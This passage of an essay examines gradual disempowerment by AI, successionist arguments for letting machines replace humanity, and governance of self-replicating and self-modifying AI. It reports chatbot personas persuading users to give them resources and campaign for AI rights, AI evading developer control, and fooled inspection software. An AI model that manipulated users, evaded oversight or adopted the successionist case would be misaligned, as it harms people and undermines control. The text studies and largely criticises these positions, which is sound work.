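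In *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026), Kulveit objects that economists change a few parameters and assume that the structure of society stays the same. This matters for Davidson's reply, because people own shares and land only while a state enforces their claims, and the state is one of the institutions in question. *Gradual Disempowerment* cites Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position and lost power to entrepreneurs.

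Ownership can also survive as a formality. Britain's tax authority is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the King does not set the taxes or decide how to spend them. Owners of AI-run companies could end up in a similar position if they routinely approved plans they did not understand. They would still live comfortably, as the King does, and their position would be safer if their AI systems told them the truth. Capital therefore seems likely to protect its owners' incomes for longer than it protects their influence, and it does not protect people who own no capital.

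### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that in gradual scenarios society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, and feedback only reinforces the danger. Real people organise, strike and change their minds. Their expectations can also change events, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could alone cause a major social upheaval before the technology arrives. The path could then branch or reverse instead of continuing smoothly.

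Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and they answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence the states and cultures that might resist. Christiano also expected popular movements for reform, but thought they would be poorly aimed and that countries that slowed down sharply would fall behind. Neither he nor Kulveit and colleagues say how strong the resistance would be, so Jedlička is right that something important is missing. But Jedlička does not say either, and an upheaval could leave people worse off.

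The timing of people's resistance may matter more than its strength. Davidson finds the slow pace of gradual disempowerment reassuring, since people will understand the problem better as it develops and can respond then. But strikes put pressure on employers only while they need workers, and tax revolts work only on governments that need the tax. People would have the most leverage early on, when the harm was hardest to see.

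### Evidence and early signs

Labour's share of income is the most obvious indicator to watch. In the United States it was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In August the bureau had reported 52.9 per cent for the second quarter, according to Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026). It has since revised the data back to 2021 and must have raised the second-quarter figure, so a difference of a tenth of a point means little. The 60 per cent that Kulveit and colleagues quote comes from a different measure, so the gap between the two figures does not represent a fall.

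AI is probably not the main cause of the fall in labour's share of income so far. The share has been falling for decades, as unions weakened and manufacturing jobs moved abroad. Over the past year, hours worked rose by 0.2 per cent and hourly pay rose by 1.0 per cent after inflation, while productivity rose by 2.1 per cent. Since late 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2 per cent a year, the same as its average since 1947. Workers are getting a smaller part of the gains, but employers as a whole are not yet doing without them. If the share fell by several percentage points within a few years while productivity grew unusually fast, that would be much stronger evidence that AI was replacing workers.

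The amount of work AI does is also an unreliable measure of how much power people have given it. At Anthropic, AI writes nearly all the code, but people still lead the research. Kulveit and colleagues therefore suggest tracking decisions as well as output, for example the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount they spend without supervision.

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) propose a way to measure this in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, written for the research organisation RAND. They look at the smallest groups whose agreement is enough to settle a decision. On a nine-person board that decides by majority, any five members form such a group, so there are 126 such groups. If AI systems take over the seats one at a time, the number of all-human groups falls from 126 to 56, 21, 6, 1 and then 0. Five-sixths of these groups are gone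 while people still hold seven of the nine seats.

AI can also reduce human influence without holding a seat. Organisations may automate people out of decisions, or AI may choose which options people see. This filtering is harder to detect than automation, because all nine members still vote and none knows what the AI left out. Moon and Boudreaux define the end state as one in which a single smallest group settles every question. A human dictatorship would also fit that definition, so the measure has to include who belongs to the group as well as its size.

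In Homeland Security Newswire's interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, Boudreaux suggests simpler warning signs: how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. A falling override rate could just mean that the AI has improved. An organisation could test whether people are still checking by occasionally inserting a bad recommendation and seeing whether anyone catches it.

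Moon and Boudreaux also want organisations to check whether they could return to human decision-making, which requires keeping people who know how to do the work. A hospital or tax office could run one department without AI for a week, as a milder version of Butler's test of dependence.

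## The proposal to accept machines as humanity's successors

Kulveit and colleagues would call it a disaster if people lost their influence, even if nobody died. But a small group of thinkers, some of them prominent in AI, would not mind if machines replaced humanity altogether, a view critics call successionism. Its supporters often conflate three claims: that machines will replace people whatever anyone does, that this would be good, and that people who object are merely siding with their own kind. None of these claims follows from the others, since the replacement could be inevitable but terrible, or wonderful but easy to prevent.

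### Children and worthy successors

In *Mind Children*, Moravec compared the machines of 1988 to newborns that still needed their parents' care. In a 1995 interview archived by Elon University, he argued that robots would no more make humanity extinct than a new generation of children makes the previous one extinct. He also thought robots were much more likely than biological children to bring people back from the dead. The comparison is partly fair, because parents do leave the world to their children, but parents normally live out their lives first, and their children can have human children of their own.

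The computer scientist Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), gave a talk on AI succession in July 2023. Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024) quotes him as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he explained his reasons. He describes people, animals and plants as replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work. He expects designed minds to understand themselves, so they could change themselves deliberately and design further minds. He ranks the move from replication to design among the four great stages of the universe and thinks people should be proud of starting it. He also says people can choose whether to regard AI systems as their offspring.

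The understanding Sutton has in mind doesn't exist yet, and design would not end selection as long as somebody or something decides which designs to keep.

Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, sets a higher standard. He wants developers to aim for a "worthy successor", an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer" to let it decide the future of life, according to text reposted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a symposium he held in New York in September 2025, where he told the audience that consciousness might be the most precious thing in the universe. He compared it to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it for now, and asked why AI should not carry it if AI could carry it further.

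Other supporters add conditions. In Faggella's *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*, the cosmologist Martin Rees says his acceptance depends on whether the successors are conscious. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) proposes handing over most high-stakes decisions, but only to AI systems that are aligned, coherent and well tested. This proposal does not require people to disappear.

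### Is succession inevitable?

Sutton gave Patel an argument in four steps:

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps. But Sutton concludes that power will pass to either AI or augmented humans, so the argument does not show that machines will replace people. The first step is also weaker than it sounds, because states that disagree about the world's future can still agree to restrain one technology, as 70 of them do with heritable gene editing. I would not put much weight on the parallel, since AI is far more profitable than edited embryos.

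Even if succession is certain in the long run, its timing and manner are still uncertain. People go to the doctor even though they know they will eventually die. There would also be little point in telling people not to resist if resistance could make no difference. In *The future of AI*, a talk given the following February, Sutton (2026) again called AI the inevitable next step and asked people to embrace it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". This advice about how to feel needs an argument that the next step is a good one.

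### Would the successors be better?

Some supporters come close to inferring worth from success. Guillaume Verdon, the physicist who founded the movement known as effective accelerationism, has said that people should follow the "will of the universe", according to AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026). He argues from thermodynamics that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy. But even if AI would win a competition with people, that would not show that it deserves to win. A forest fire also captures energy and turns it into entropy, and Bostrom's plague was fitter than the mammals it killed.

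Successionists have a better argument from wellbeing. Total utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness minus suffering, whoever feels them. Schwitzgebel points out in *Superhuman Moral Standing* that, on this view, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much greater weight. An asteroid that killed everyone would probably end civilisation on Earth, but AI systems that replaced people could continue it. A total utilitarian who thinks the two events equally bad must therefore explain why the machines' lives would be worth less.

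The obvious explanation is that the machines might not be conscious, in which case nobody would be there to enjoy what they built. Nobody knows how to settle this. Some invented figures show why the uncertainty matters even to someone who expects a great deal from machines. Suppose a machine civilisation would be worth 10 times as much as a human one if its members were conscious and nothing if they were not, and that the chances are even. Handing over now has an expected value of

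0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5

compared with 1 for keeping the world human. On these figures people should hand over at once, if those are the only choices. But suppose they could wait until they knew the answer, at the cost of a fraction *c* of all future value. They would then hand over only to conscious machines, and waiting would be worth

(1 − c) × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) = 5.5 × (1 − c)

This is more than 5 as long as *c* is below about 9 per cent. If the future lasts a billion years, a delay of 10,000 years takes up only 0.001 per cent of it. The reason for waiting is that people can still hand over control later, but probably can't get it back once they have.

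Waiting achieves nothing if nobody ever learns anything about machine consciousness, and it could be harmful if people ruin their civilisation in the meantime. Hanson has come to worry about the second possibility, and in Faggella's *A Successor Must be Adaptive* he warns that humanity is losing the adaptive capacities that once made civilisations robust.

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), Kulveit argues that people could become much wiser, individually and collectively, before deciding whether to accept successors. He also accuses successionists of defending a modest claim, that some kind of succession might one day be desirable, as if it supported whichever successors are likely to arrive if nobody intervenes. This seems to me the main problem with the idea of a worthy successor, because competition between companies may decide which machine people get, even if they would choose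 the one Faggella describes.

Even "gladly prefer" is a poor test, because a sufficiently persuasive machine could meet Faggella's definition without being wise. Kulveit notes that some personas of ChatGPT's 4o model have already persuaded users to give them resources and campaign for AI rights, without making any obvious progress in moral philosophy.

### Is resistance only prejudice?

Vox reports that in 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for objecting to a future run by digital minds. Hanson makes the charge in more detail in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), where he argues that AI systems will be "literally our descendants". He defines "genes" as whatever codes for the behaviour of a being and its descendants, and he thinks that most human genes in this sense have been in culture for at least 10,000 years. He argues that people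 are now giving AI systems a taste for laughter, friendship, law and democracy, which those systems will pass on when they build better ones. He considers it an evolutionary mistake to fight AI for being strange, since natural selection favours those who favour their descendants.

Hanson compares opponents of AI to someone who would forbid anyone to leave Earth for fear that people in space would eventually outnumber those on Earth. He thinks this makes no sense before anyone lives in space, because the people there would also be descendants of people on Earth. But he allows an exception for those who expect their own descendants to be less suited to space than other people's. Nearly everyone is in that position with AI, because software will be better suited than their grandchildren to a world of software minds.

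Hanson would answer that the software counts as their descendants too. *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024), a post on a blog about cultural evolution, rejects this part of his argument. Protective instincts towards children evolved because they helped pass on DNA, and an AI carries none of its makers' DNA, however much of their culture it has absorbed. Evolutionary success is a strange guide to conduct in any case, since hardly anyone thinks it is a mistake to have fewer children than they could.

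Hanson's other argument is that human values will drift anyway. Future people may come to differ from the living as much as AI would, so it looks arbitrary to fear only the AI. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes this seriously but concludes that if today's people would find their descendants' values worthless even after full reflection, those who care about the future have a reason to steer human values as well. Modern people are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix their values, but this doesn't settle the question, because beings that wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that nobody had interfered. Carlsmith asks instead whether the Greeks would approve of modern values on reflection. Aristotle might, if someone could have shown him that slavery was wrong, but Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with how values changed. Carlsmith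 still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value.

He also argues that fear of difference is not always prejudice, since it is reasonable to fear a man who likes to murder. Hanson expects shared human values and legal and social pressure to keep AI systems from being more murderous than people. Carlsmith thinks Hanson takes too much for granted, particularly that the law would still restrain AI systems once they held most of the power. Patel made a similar point about kinship when he told Sutton that the Nazis were human, but nobody would feel comfortable handing them the future for that reason.

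People can object to being replaced by machines even if they feel no loyalty to their species. Those now alive have an interest in staying alive and keeping what they own, and overriding that interest would be wrong whatever they were made of. Kulveit argues that most people want their children to inherit the future, so successionists could succeed only by force or deception. Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary. This view is hard to reconcile with his advice not to resist succession, unless nearly everyone comes to want it.

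### Why the view spreads, and how far

Kulveit thinks successionism is false and dangerous, but most of his essay explains why it would spread whether or not it were true. People who build AI usually know the arguments that it could end in catastrophe, and they also want to think of themselves as good. Believing that AI is humanity's rightful heir resolves this tension by letting them see themselves as heroes on the winning side of history. The belief can draw on ideas and attitudes that are already common, such as disgust at human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the image of AI as a child and the idea that progress cannot be stopped. AI systems may also help it spread. Without moderation, personas that claim to be conscious and form bonds with users get more attention and resources, and they tend to promote ideas of partnership between humans and AI. Companies select against such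 personas when they train their products to seem harmless.

This plausibly explains why the view appeals to people in AI companies, but it doesn't show that the view is wrong. Hanson has an equally convenient explanation for his opponents' hostility to AI, which he attributes to an evolved fear of strangers, and both explanations could be true.

It is unclear how many people are successionists. According to AI Frontiers, the researcher Andrew Critch guesses that about 5 per cent of AI professionals would accept human extinction because AI will be fitter, and about 10 per cent because it will be morally superior. Vox's reporter met people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI at the New York symposium, so the idea has an audience in the industry, though its size is unknown.

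Pollsters seem to have asked the public about related questions but not about the proposal itself, and mostly in the United States. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a 2025 survey of 1,509 adults, found that 69 per cent were concerned about AI dominating humans, though 28 per cent were only "somewhat" concerned. Half of the Americans polled by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, thought it very likely that advanced AI would do significant harm without proper safeguards. Yet 49.5 per cent of Americans in a July 2026 survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) disagreed that creating AI would be wrong regardless of its benefits, a view someone can hold while still being appalled by the idea of a successor.

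### Which outcomes would be catastrophic

The two sides often use "extinction" for different events. Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that philosophers have not agreed on what "humanity" means. If it means whatever carries on human culture, humanity would survive in Moravec's robots after the last person died. According to AI Frontiers, Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished the risk to intelligent life that began on Earth from the risk to humans in particular. A future of happy machines and no people would be a total loss for humans but perhaps no loss for intelligent life from Earth.

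The table applies four standards to three outcomes. Not everyone who holds a standard would accept the verdict.

| What matters most | People die out and nothing conscious follows | People survive in comfort without influence | People die out and machines with alien values live good lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's future in human hands (Kulveit) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| The interests of people now alive | Catastrophe if it cuts their lives short | Bearable while the comfort lasts | Catastrophe if it cuts their lives short |
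| Total wellbeing | Catastrophe | Acceptable if the machines live well | Possibly the best outcome |
| Growing intelligence and use of energy (Verdon) | Acceptable if the machines keep growing | Acceptable | Acceptable |

Successionists therefore disagree about whether it matters that our successors are conscious. Faggella and Rees would share their critics' horror at a world of intelligent machines without consciousness, but Verdon's standard gives no reason to object to it.

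In one paper, Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that would give 99.99 per cent of resources to digital minds, which could enjoy them far more than people can, and 0.01 per cent to humans. If the economy grew 10,000-fold, the human share would equal everything humanity has today. AI Frontiers objects that utilitarians forced to choose between humans and machines would choose the machines. Humans would also have to rely on the machines to keep the agreement, because they would lack the influence to enforce it.

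## What would let humanity choose: world government, agreement or strong defence

People can accept or refuse machine successors only if their wishes affect which technologies spread, and some writers doubt that they do. The French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued that "technique", his word for all the rational, efficient methods in every field of human activity, had become autonomous and obeyed its own laws. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner found similar ideas in the writings of physicists, novelists and philosophers, and in the memoirs of Hitler's armaments minister, Albert Speer, who used them as a partial excuse. Winner admitted the idea looks bizarre but set out to find what was reasonable in it.

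### Choices with unchosen results

One of Winner's cases comes from Pertti Pelto's study of the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in Finland. In the 1960s they replaced skis and dog sleds with snowmobiles, which let them finish the annual roundup in a single operation. They no longer had to stay close to the animals all winter, so tame reindeer went wild, and then only organised groups on snowmobiles could round them up. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Many families could not afford a machine and its upkeep, so they sold their animals and gave up herding, and a highly egalitarian society very quickly became unequal.

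The herders chose the snowmobile without choosing its wider effects, and a family with regrets could not simply go back to skis once the reindeer were wild. Winner suggests the term "technological drift" for this process, in which people adopt many innovations for narrow reasons and the innovations combine to produce results that nobody foresaw. He thinks democratic politics handles drift badly because people organise to defend interests they know are under threat, and they often notice the harm from drift only after it has happened.

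The claim of drift is more modest than Ellul's. The encyclopedia entry *Autonomous Technology* notes that Winner criticised Ellul for ignoring human agency, since it was people who let technology get out of hand.

People may also fail to stop a process because they believe they can't. On 1 August 1914 Kaiser Wilhelm heard that Britain might keep France out of the war, and he ordered his army to halt its advance in the west. His chief of staff, General von Moltke, told him this was impossible. The plan had taken a year to prepare, and one of the 40 army corps alone needed 140 trains, with as many again for supplies. Yet the historian Barbara Tuchman, whom Winner cites, pointed to evidence that the army could have stopped. Dotson (2015) sees a similar problem in democracies, where the belief that a technology is unavoidable makes it harder for citizens to control it.

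In 2015 the political scientist Allan Dafoe proposed that military and economic competition steers the development of technology. People can choose which machines to build and how to use them, but states and firms that choose less effective ones tend to lose wars or customers. The path of technology may therefore look nearly fixed over several centuries, even though a historian who studies one workshop will see free choices.

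Competition cannot make a state adapt, even though it can punish one that doesn't. Haym and Motin (2025), in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*, ask why Meiji Japan modernised its state and Qing China failed to, though both faced foreign threats. If Dafoe is broadly right, people could regain the power to choose by stopping the competition or protecting themselves from it.

### Evolutionary futures and the spread of farming

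Guive Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* examines what would let humanity choose. Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one that competition pushes in a direction almost no one would have chosen. Such a future could still turn out well, because the definition concerns only how it comes about. The definition excludes competition that people set up on purpose, such as a regulated market, and compromises that fully satisfy nobody, since the parties chose them.

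The main historical example is farming. Suppose a valley can feed either 50 hunter-gatherers or 500 farmers. When the farmers multiply and want the next valley, they outnumber its inhabitants ten to one. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or take up farming, and over thousands of years nearly everyone became a farmer. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond called farming "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not a mistake, because nobody chose it for humanity.

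The example of farming clearly shows how competition can spread a way of life that makes people worse off. It is less clear that almost nobody would have chosen farming, because the hunter-gatherers' preferences cannot be known and some may have started planting willingly. Farming also made cities and modern medicine possible, which the early farmers did not live to see, so a change that people did not choose can have results that later generations value.

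Competition seems weaker today. For example, many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and the restrictions probably hold back their economies. Assadi argues that countries have this freedom because technology now changes too quickly for any set of institutions to outcompete the others before conditions change again. If progress slowed, selection would have more time to work, and the freedom might not last. AI complicates this argument because the effect of selection depends on how many rounds take place between technological changes. AI lineages that produced a new generation every few days could go through many rounds even while technology was changing fast.

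### A world government

A world government could use its monopoly on force to ban practices that are profitable but unwelcome in the long run. Bostrom argued that only a singleton could control evolution permanently, whereas Assadi allows that strong agreement between states or strong defence might also be enough.

Political units have grown larger over history, but no state has ever ruled the whole world. *The Time of Perils* (2025) argues that several prominent theories of international relations predict a world system of governance if humanity does not die out first. To control technological change, a system that could settle disputes between states would also need the power to stop all of them from using a profitable technology.

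States might give up power voluntarily, though so far they have given up little. The International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, helps countries with civilian nuclear power and withholds this help from those it believes are seeking nuclear weapons, but it cannot use force against them.

The alternative is conquest, which might become possible if one country's economy suddenly grew much faster than the rest. The industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent. Assadi suggests that a similar acceleration might take a country from 15 per cent to, say, 95 per cent. That seems too high. Relative to the rest of the world, Britain's output grew by a factor of

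(15 / 85) / (1 / 99) ≈ 17.5

The same growth would take a country that starts at 15 per cent to

17.5 × (15 / 85) ≈ 3.1 times the output of everyone else

which is about 76 per cent of the total. Even that might not be enough for conquest. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and the artillery within range of Seoul give it far more than a twentieth of the influence. A would-be conqueror would probably also need a military breakthrough, such as a reliable defence against missiles. AI might provide both the growth and the breakthrough, but several countries could get them at about the same time.

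A world government would also have to last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each century, its chance of surviving for 10,000 years would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. After a collapse, the successor states could start competing again.

### Agreement between rivals

Rivals can also agree to give up something that would benefit each of them. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. Each fisher drew a starting place by lot and moved along by one place every day, so everybody got a turn at the best spots. The fishers enforced the rules themselves. States have done something similar by limiting CFCs, which damage the ozone layer.

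Cheating must have been easy to spot in Alanya, because a fisher who took someone else's place would soon meet its rightful occupant. It is much harder to see what a company or an army is doing with AI inside a data centre, and this kind of private information can prevent an agreement that would benefit everyone. Assadi explains the problem using the political scientist James Fearon's work on war.

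Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100, and a war would cost each 10. Both believe that the first state has a 60 per cent chance of winning. The first state can expect 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and the second 40 − 10 = 30, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives the first state between 50 and 70. Now suppose the first state has a secret weapon that raises its chance to 90 per cent. It will accept no less than 80, while the second state, which doesn't know about the weapon, still wants at least 30. Their demands add up to 110, which is more than the territory is worth. The first state could reveal the weapon, but then its rival might find a way to counter it. Anthropic gave a similar reason for not publishing the causes of its faster AI research. Cryptography may eventually help, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

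Even with no secrets, each side has to trust the other to keep its word. A state that receives 60 per cent of the territory becomes stronger and may come back for more. Jon Hovi and colleagues proposed one remedy for climate treaties, in which every country pays a deposit in advance and loses it if caught cheating. If a country would gain 20 by cheating and inspectors catch half of all cheats, the deposit has to be more than 20 / 0.5 = 40. This could deter ordinary violations, but not cheating that gave a country a permanent lead in AI, because the lead would be worth far more than any deposit.

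Rivals might instead build machines together to enforce their treaties, but each side would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with them. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked trustworthy but could be fooled. The winning program changed the amount of data it examined, so an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a warhead. A country using it could have got credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. Some writers expect advanced AI systems to avoid this problem by showing one another their code. Assadi doubts this because systems built like today's might find their own workings almost as hard to read as people find their own brains.

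Agreement would be easier if the parties wanted the same things. Better knowledge could settle some disputes about policy, and moral views might converge. Greater wealth could also help, since people who already have plenty have less to gain from taking more. But the effect of wealth depends on human psychology, which long competition could change. The settlers in Hanson's model, for example, spend everything on spreading, so greater wealth would not make them want less.

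### Defence that makes rivals irrelevant

If a community needs few resources to defend itself against much stronger rivals, it can ignore them and live as it likes. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands were once in this position because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean, where some people still live by hunting and gathering. A defensive advantage can easily disappear, as the islanders' did when ships improved.

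Nobody knows whether advanced technology will favour attack or defence. The expansion of the universe will eventually put groups of galaxies out of one another's reach, but not for tens of billions of years. A community would have to keep its values intact until then, like Shulman's Eudaimonians.

Strong defence also does not limit competition within a community. A well-defended country could still undergo gradual disempowerment if its firms had to replace their workers to survive, so it would need a government able to restrain those firms. A country that oppressed its people could also use its defences to keep outsiders from helping them.

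### The chance that all three are missing

If an evolutionary future is certain without any of these conditions, the chance that all three are missing sets a minimum for its probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong agreement, given no world government) × P(no strong defence, given neither)

With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, this gives

0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18

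The true figure could be higher, because each condition only makes choice possible. A world government, for example, might let harmful competition continue. The figure could also be lower, because people might escape an evolutionary future without any of the conditions. If the absence of all three led to such a future only 70 per cent of the time, the minimum would fall from 18 per cent to about 13 per cent. Human extinction or a seizure of power by AI could also come first. A 20 per cent chance of that would reduce the original minimum to 0.18 × 0.8, or about 14 per cent.

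The second value assumes that states have failed to form a world government. Such states might also be bad at reaching agreements, so the value could be 0.8 instead of 0.6, which would raise the minimum to 24 per cent.

Assadi uses the calculation to show how confident someone must be to dismiss the problem, not to defend a particular figure. To bring the minimum below 1 per cent, they would have to be 99 per cent sure of one condition, or more than 78 per cent sure of each in turn. That is high confidence in arrangements that have never existed on a world scale.

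An evolutionary future could be very likely and still not be a good problem to work on. If competition usually overrides what people decide, a decision to stop competition may not achieve much. Assadi suspects that trying to prevent an evolutionary future would do less good than working against more immediate dangers.

### AI that preserves values

AI could also make it easier for humanity to choose its future. Values change partly because people die and their successors disagree with them, and the people who wrote a constitution cannot explain what they meant after they die. AI systems need not age, and Assadi suggests that a civilisation could give them detailed goals and let them run the economy and enforce the law, then restore an earlier version if their goals began to drift.

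Copying would protect the goals well against random damage. Suppose a civilisation keeps three copies and restores any copy that disagrees with the other two. If each copy has an independent 1 per cent chance of damage in a year, the chance that at least two are damaged is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

or about 3 in 10,000. But if the goals were wrong from the start, all three copies would agree on the mistake. As METR's review of Anthropic suggests, a developer today could not be sure which values it was preserving.

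The values might also be bad. In Assadi's account, humanity would count as having chosen its future if "some group of humans" had set the goals, even if that group were a dictator's inner circle. Even a well-meaning government might make its errors permanent, and if one had done so in 1750, slavery might never have ended. Bostrom warned that an oppressive world regime could be permanent, and Bryan Caplan adds that it could protect itself by following the simple rule "Avoid all change". AI that preserved the regime's goals, or medicine that kept its leaders alive, would remove the succession crises that have ended many tyrannies.

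A safer plan would be to preserve a procedure, such as regular elections with a right to amend the rules, and let later generations decide what they value. But if people can amend the rules, competition can push them to do so.

### What present measures cover

Müller and colleagues propose guardrails on the evolution of AI. People would have to approve any replication. Regulators would treat modified versions of a model, and small add-ons that change its behaviour, as genetic material. Developers and regulators would also change the pressures that decide which systems spread. The proposal assumes that somebody can impose these controls everywhere.

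Rana and Singh turn this into rules that an inspector could check. Developers of high-impact agents would keep lineage records of changes to each agent's instructions, memory, tools and add-ons. No agent would be allowed to acquire cloud computing by itself or deploy itself without supervision. Every variant would carry a digital signature that its operator could revoke, and developers would test in advance whether they could shut the agent down.

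These rules address a gap in most current frameworks, which look at what a model can do and how people intend to use it, even though an agent can change a good deal after its release. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a system in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory during a single continuous run. The ban on acquiring cloud computing looks fairly easy to enforce, because the companies that rent out computers could check who their customers are. The records would be less useful against people who run altered models on their own machines and report nothing. Those agents most need watching, because imperfect control favours whatever evades it.

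No government has adopted either proposal, but three American states have passed broader laws for the largest AI developers. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California has required published frameworks since January 2026 and allows 15 days for incident reports. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

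California's law comes closest to addressing AI evolution. It counts a model evading its developer's control as a possible catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to explain how they manage the risks of using models internally, which is where AI-built successors would first appear. But it does not stop a company from letting a model copy itself or design the next one. The penalties are also small. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is at most 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of any company the law covers.

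The international measures are weaker still. On 9 November 2026 six countries and ten companies, including France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework with independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026).

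| Measure | AI that copies itself | AI-built successors | Who enforces it | Who is outside it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues' guardrails | Only with human approval | Control over what successors inherit | Nobody yet | Nobody, in principle |
| Rana and Singh's thresholds | No unsupervised self-deployment | Records required, but no ban | Nobody yet | Developers of lower-impact systems |
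| California, New York and Illinois laws | No specific limit | No specific limit | State authorities | Smaller developers and those beyond the states' reach |
| Paris Call | No common limit | No common limit | Nobody | The United States, China, Google and Meta, among others |
| UN proposal | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these measures comes close to a world government or a strong defence, and the Paris Call is not yet a strong agreement. It leaves out the two leading AI powers and gives its signers no way to punish one another for cheating. Countries have restrained heritable gene editing without a treaty, but much less money is at stake there.

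A ban on AI systems that copy themselves without approval may therefore be easier to agree on than limits on AI-built successors. A company gives up little by promising that its models will not rent computers for themselves, and even Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The leading companies would give up much more by accepting limits on successors, because they are counting on using AI to do AI research to stay ahead.
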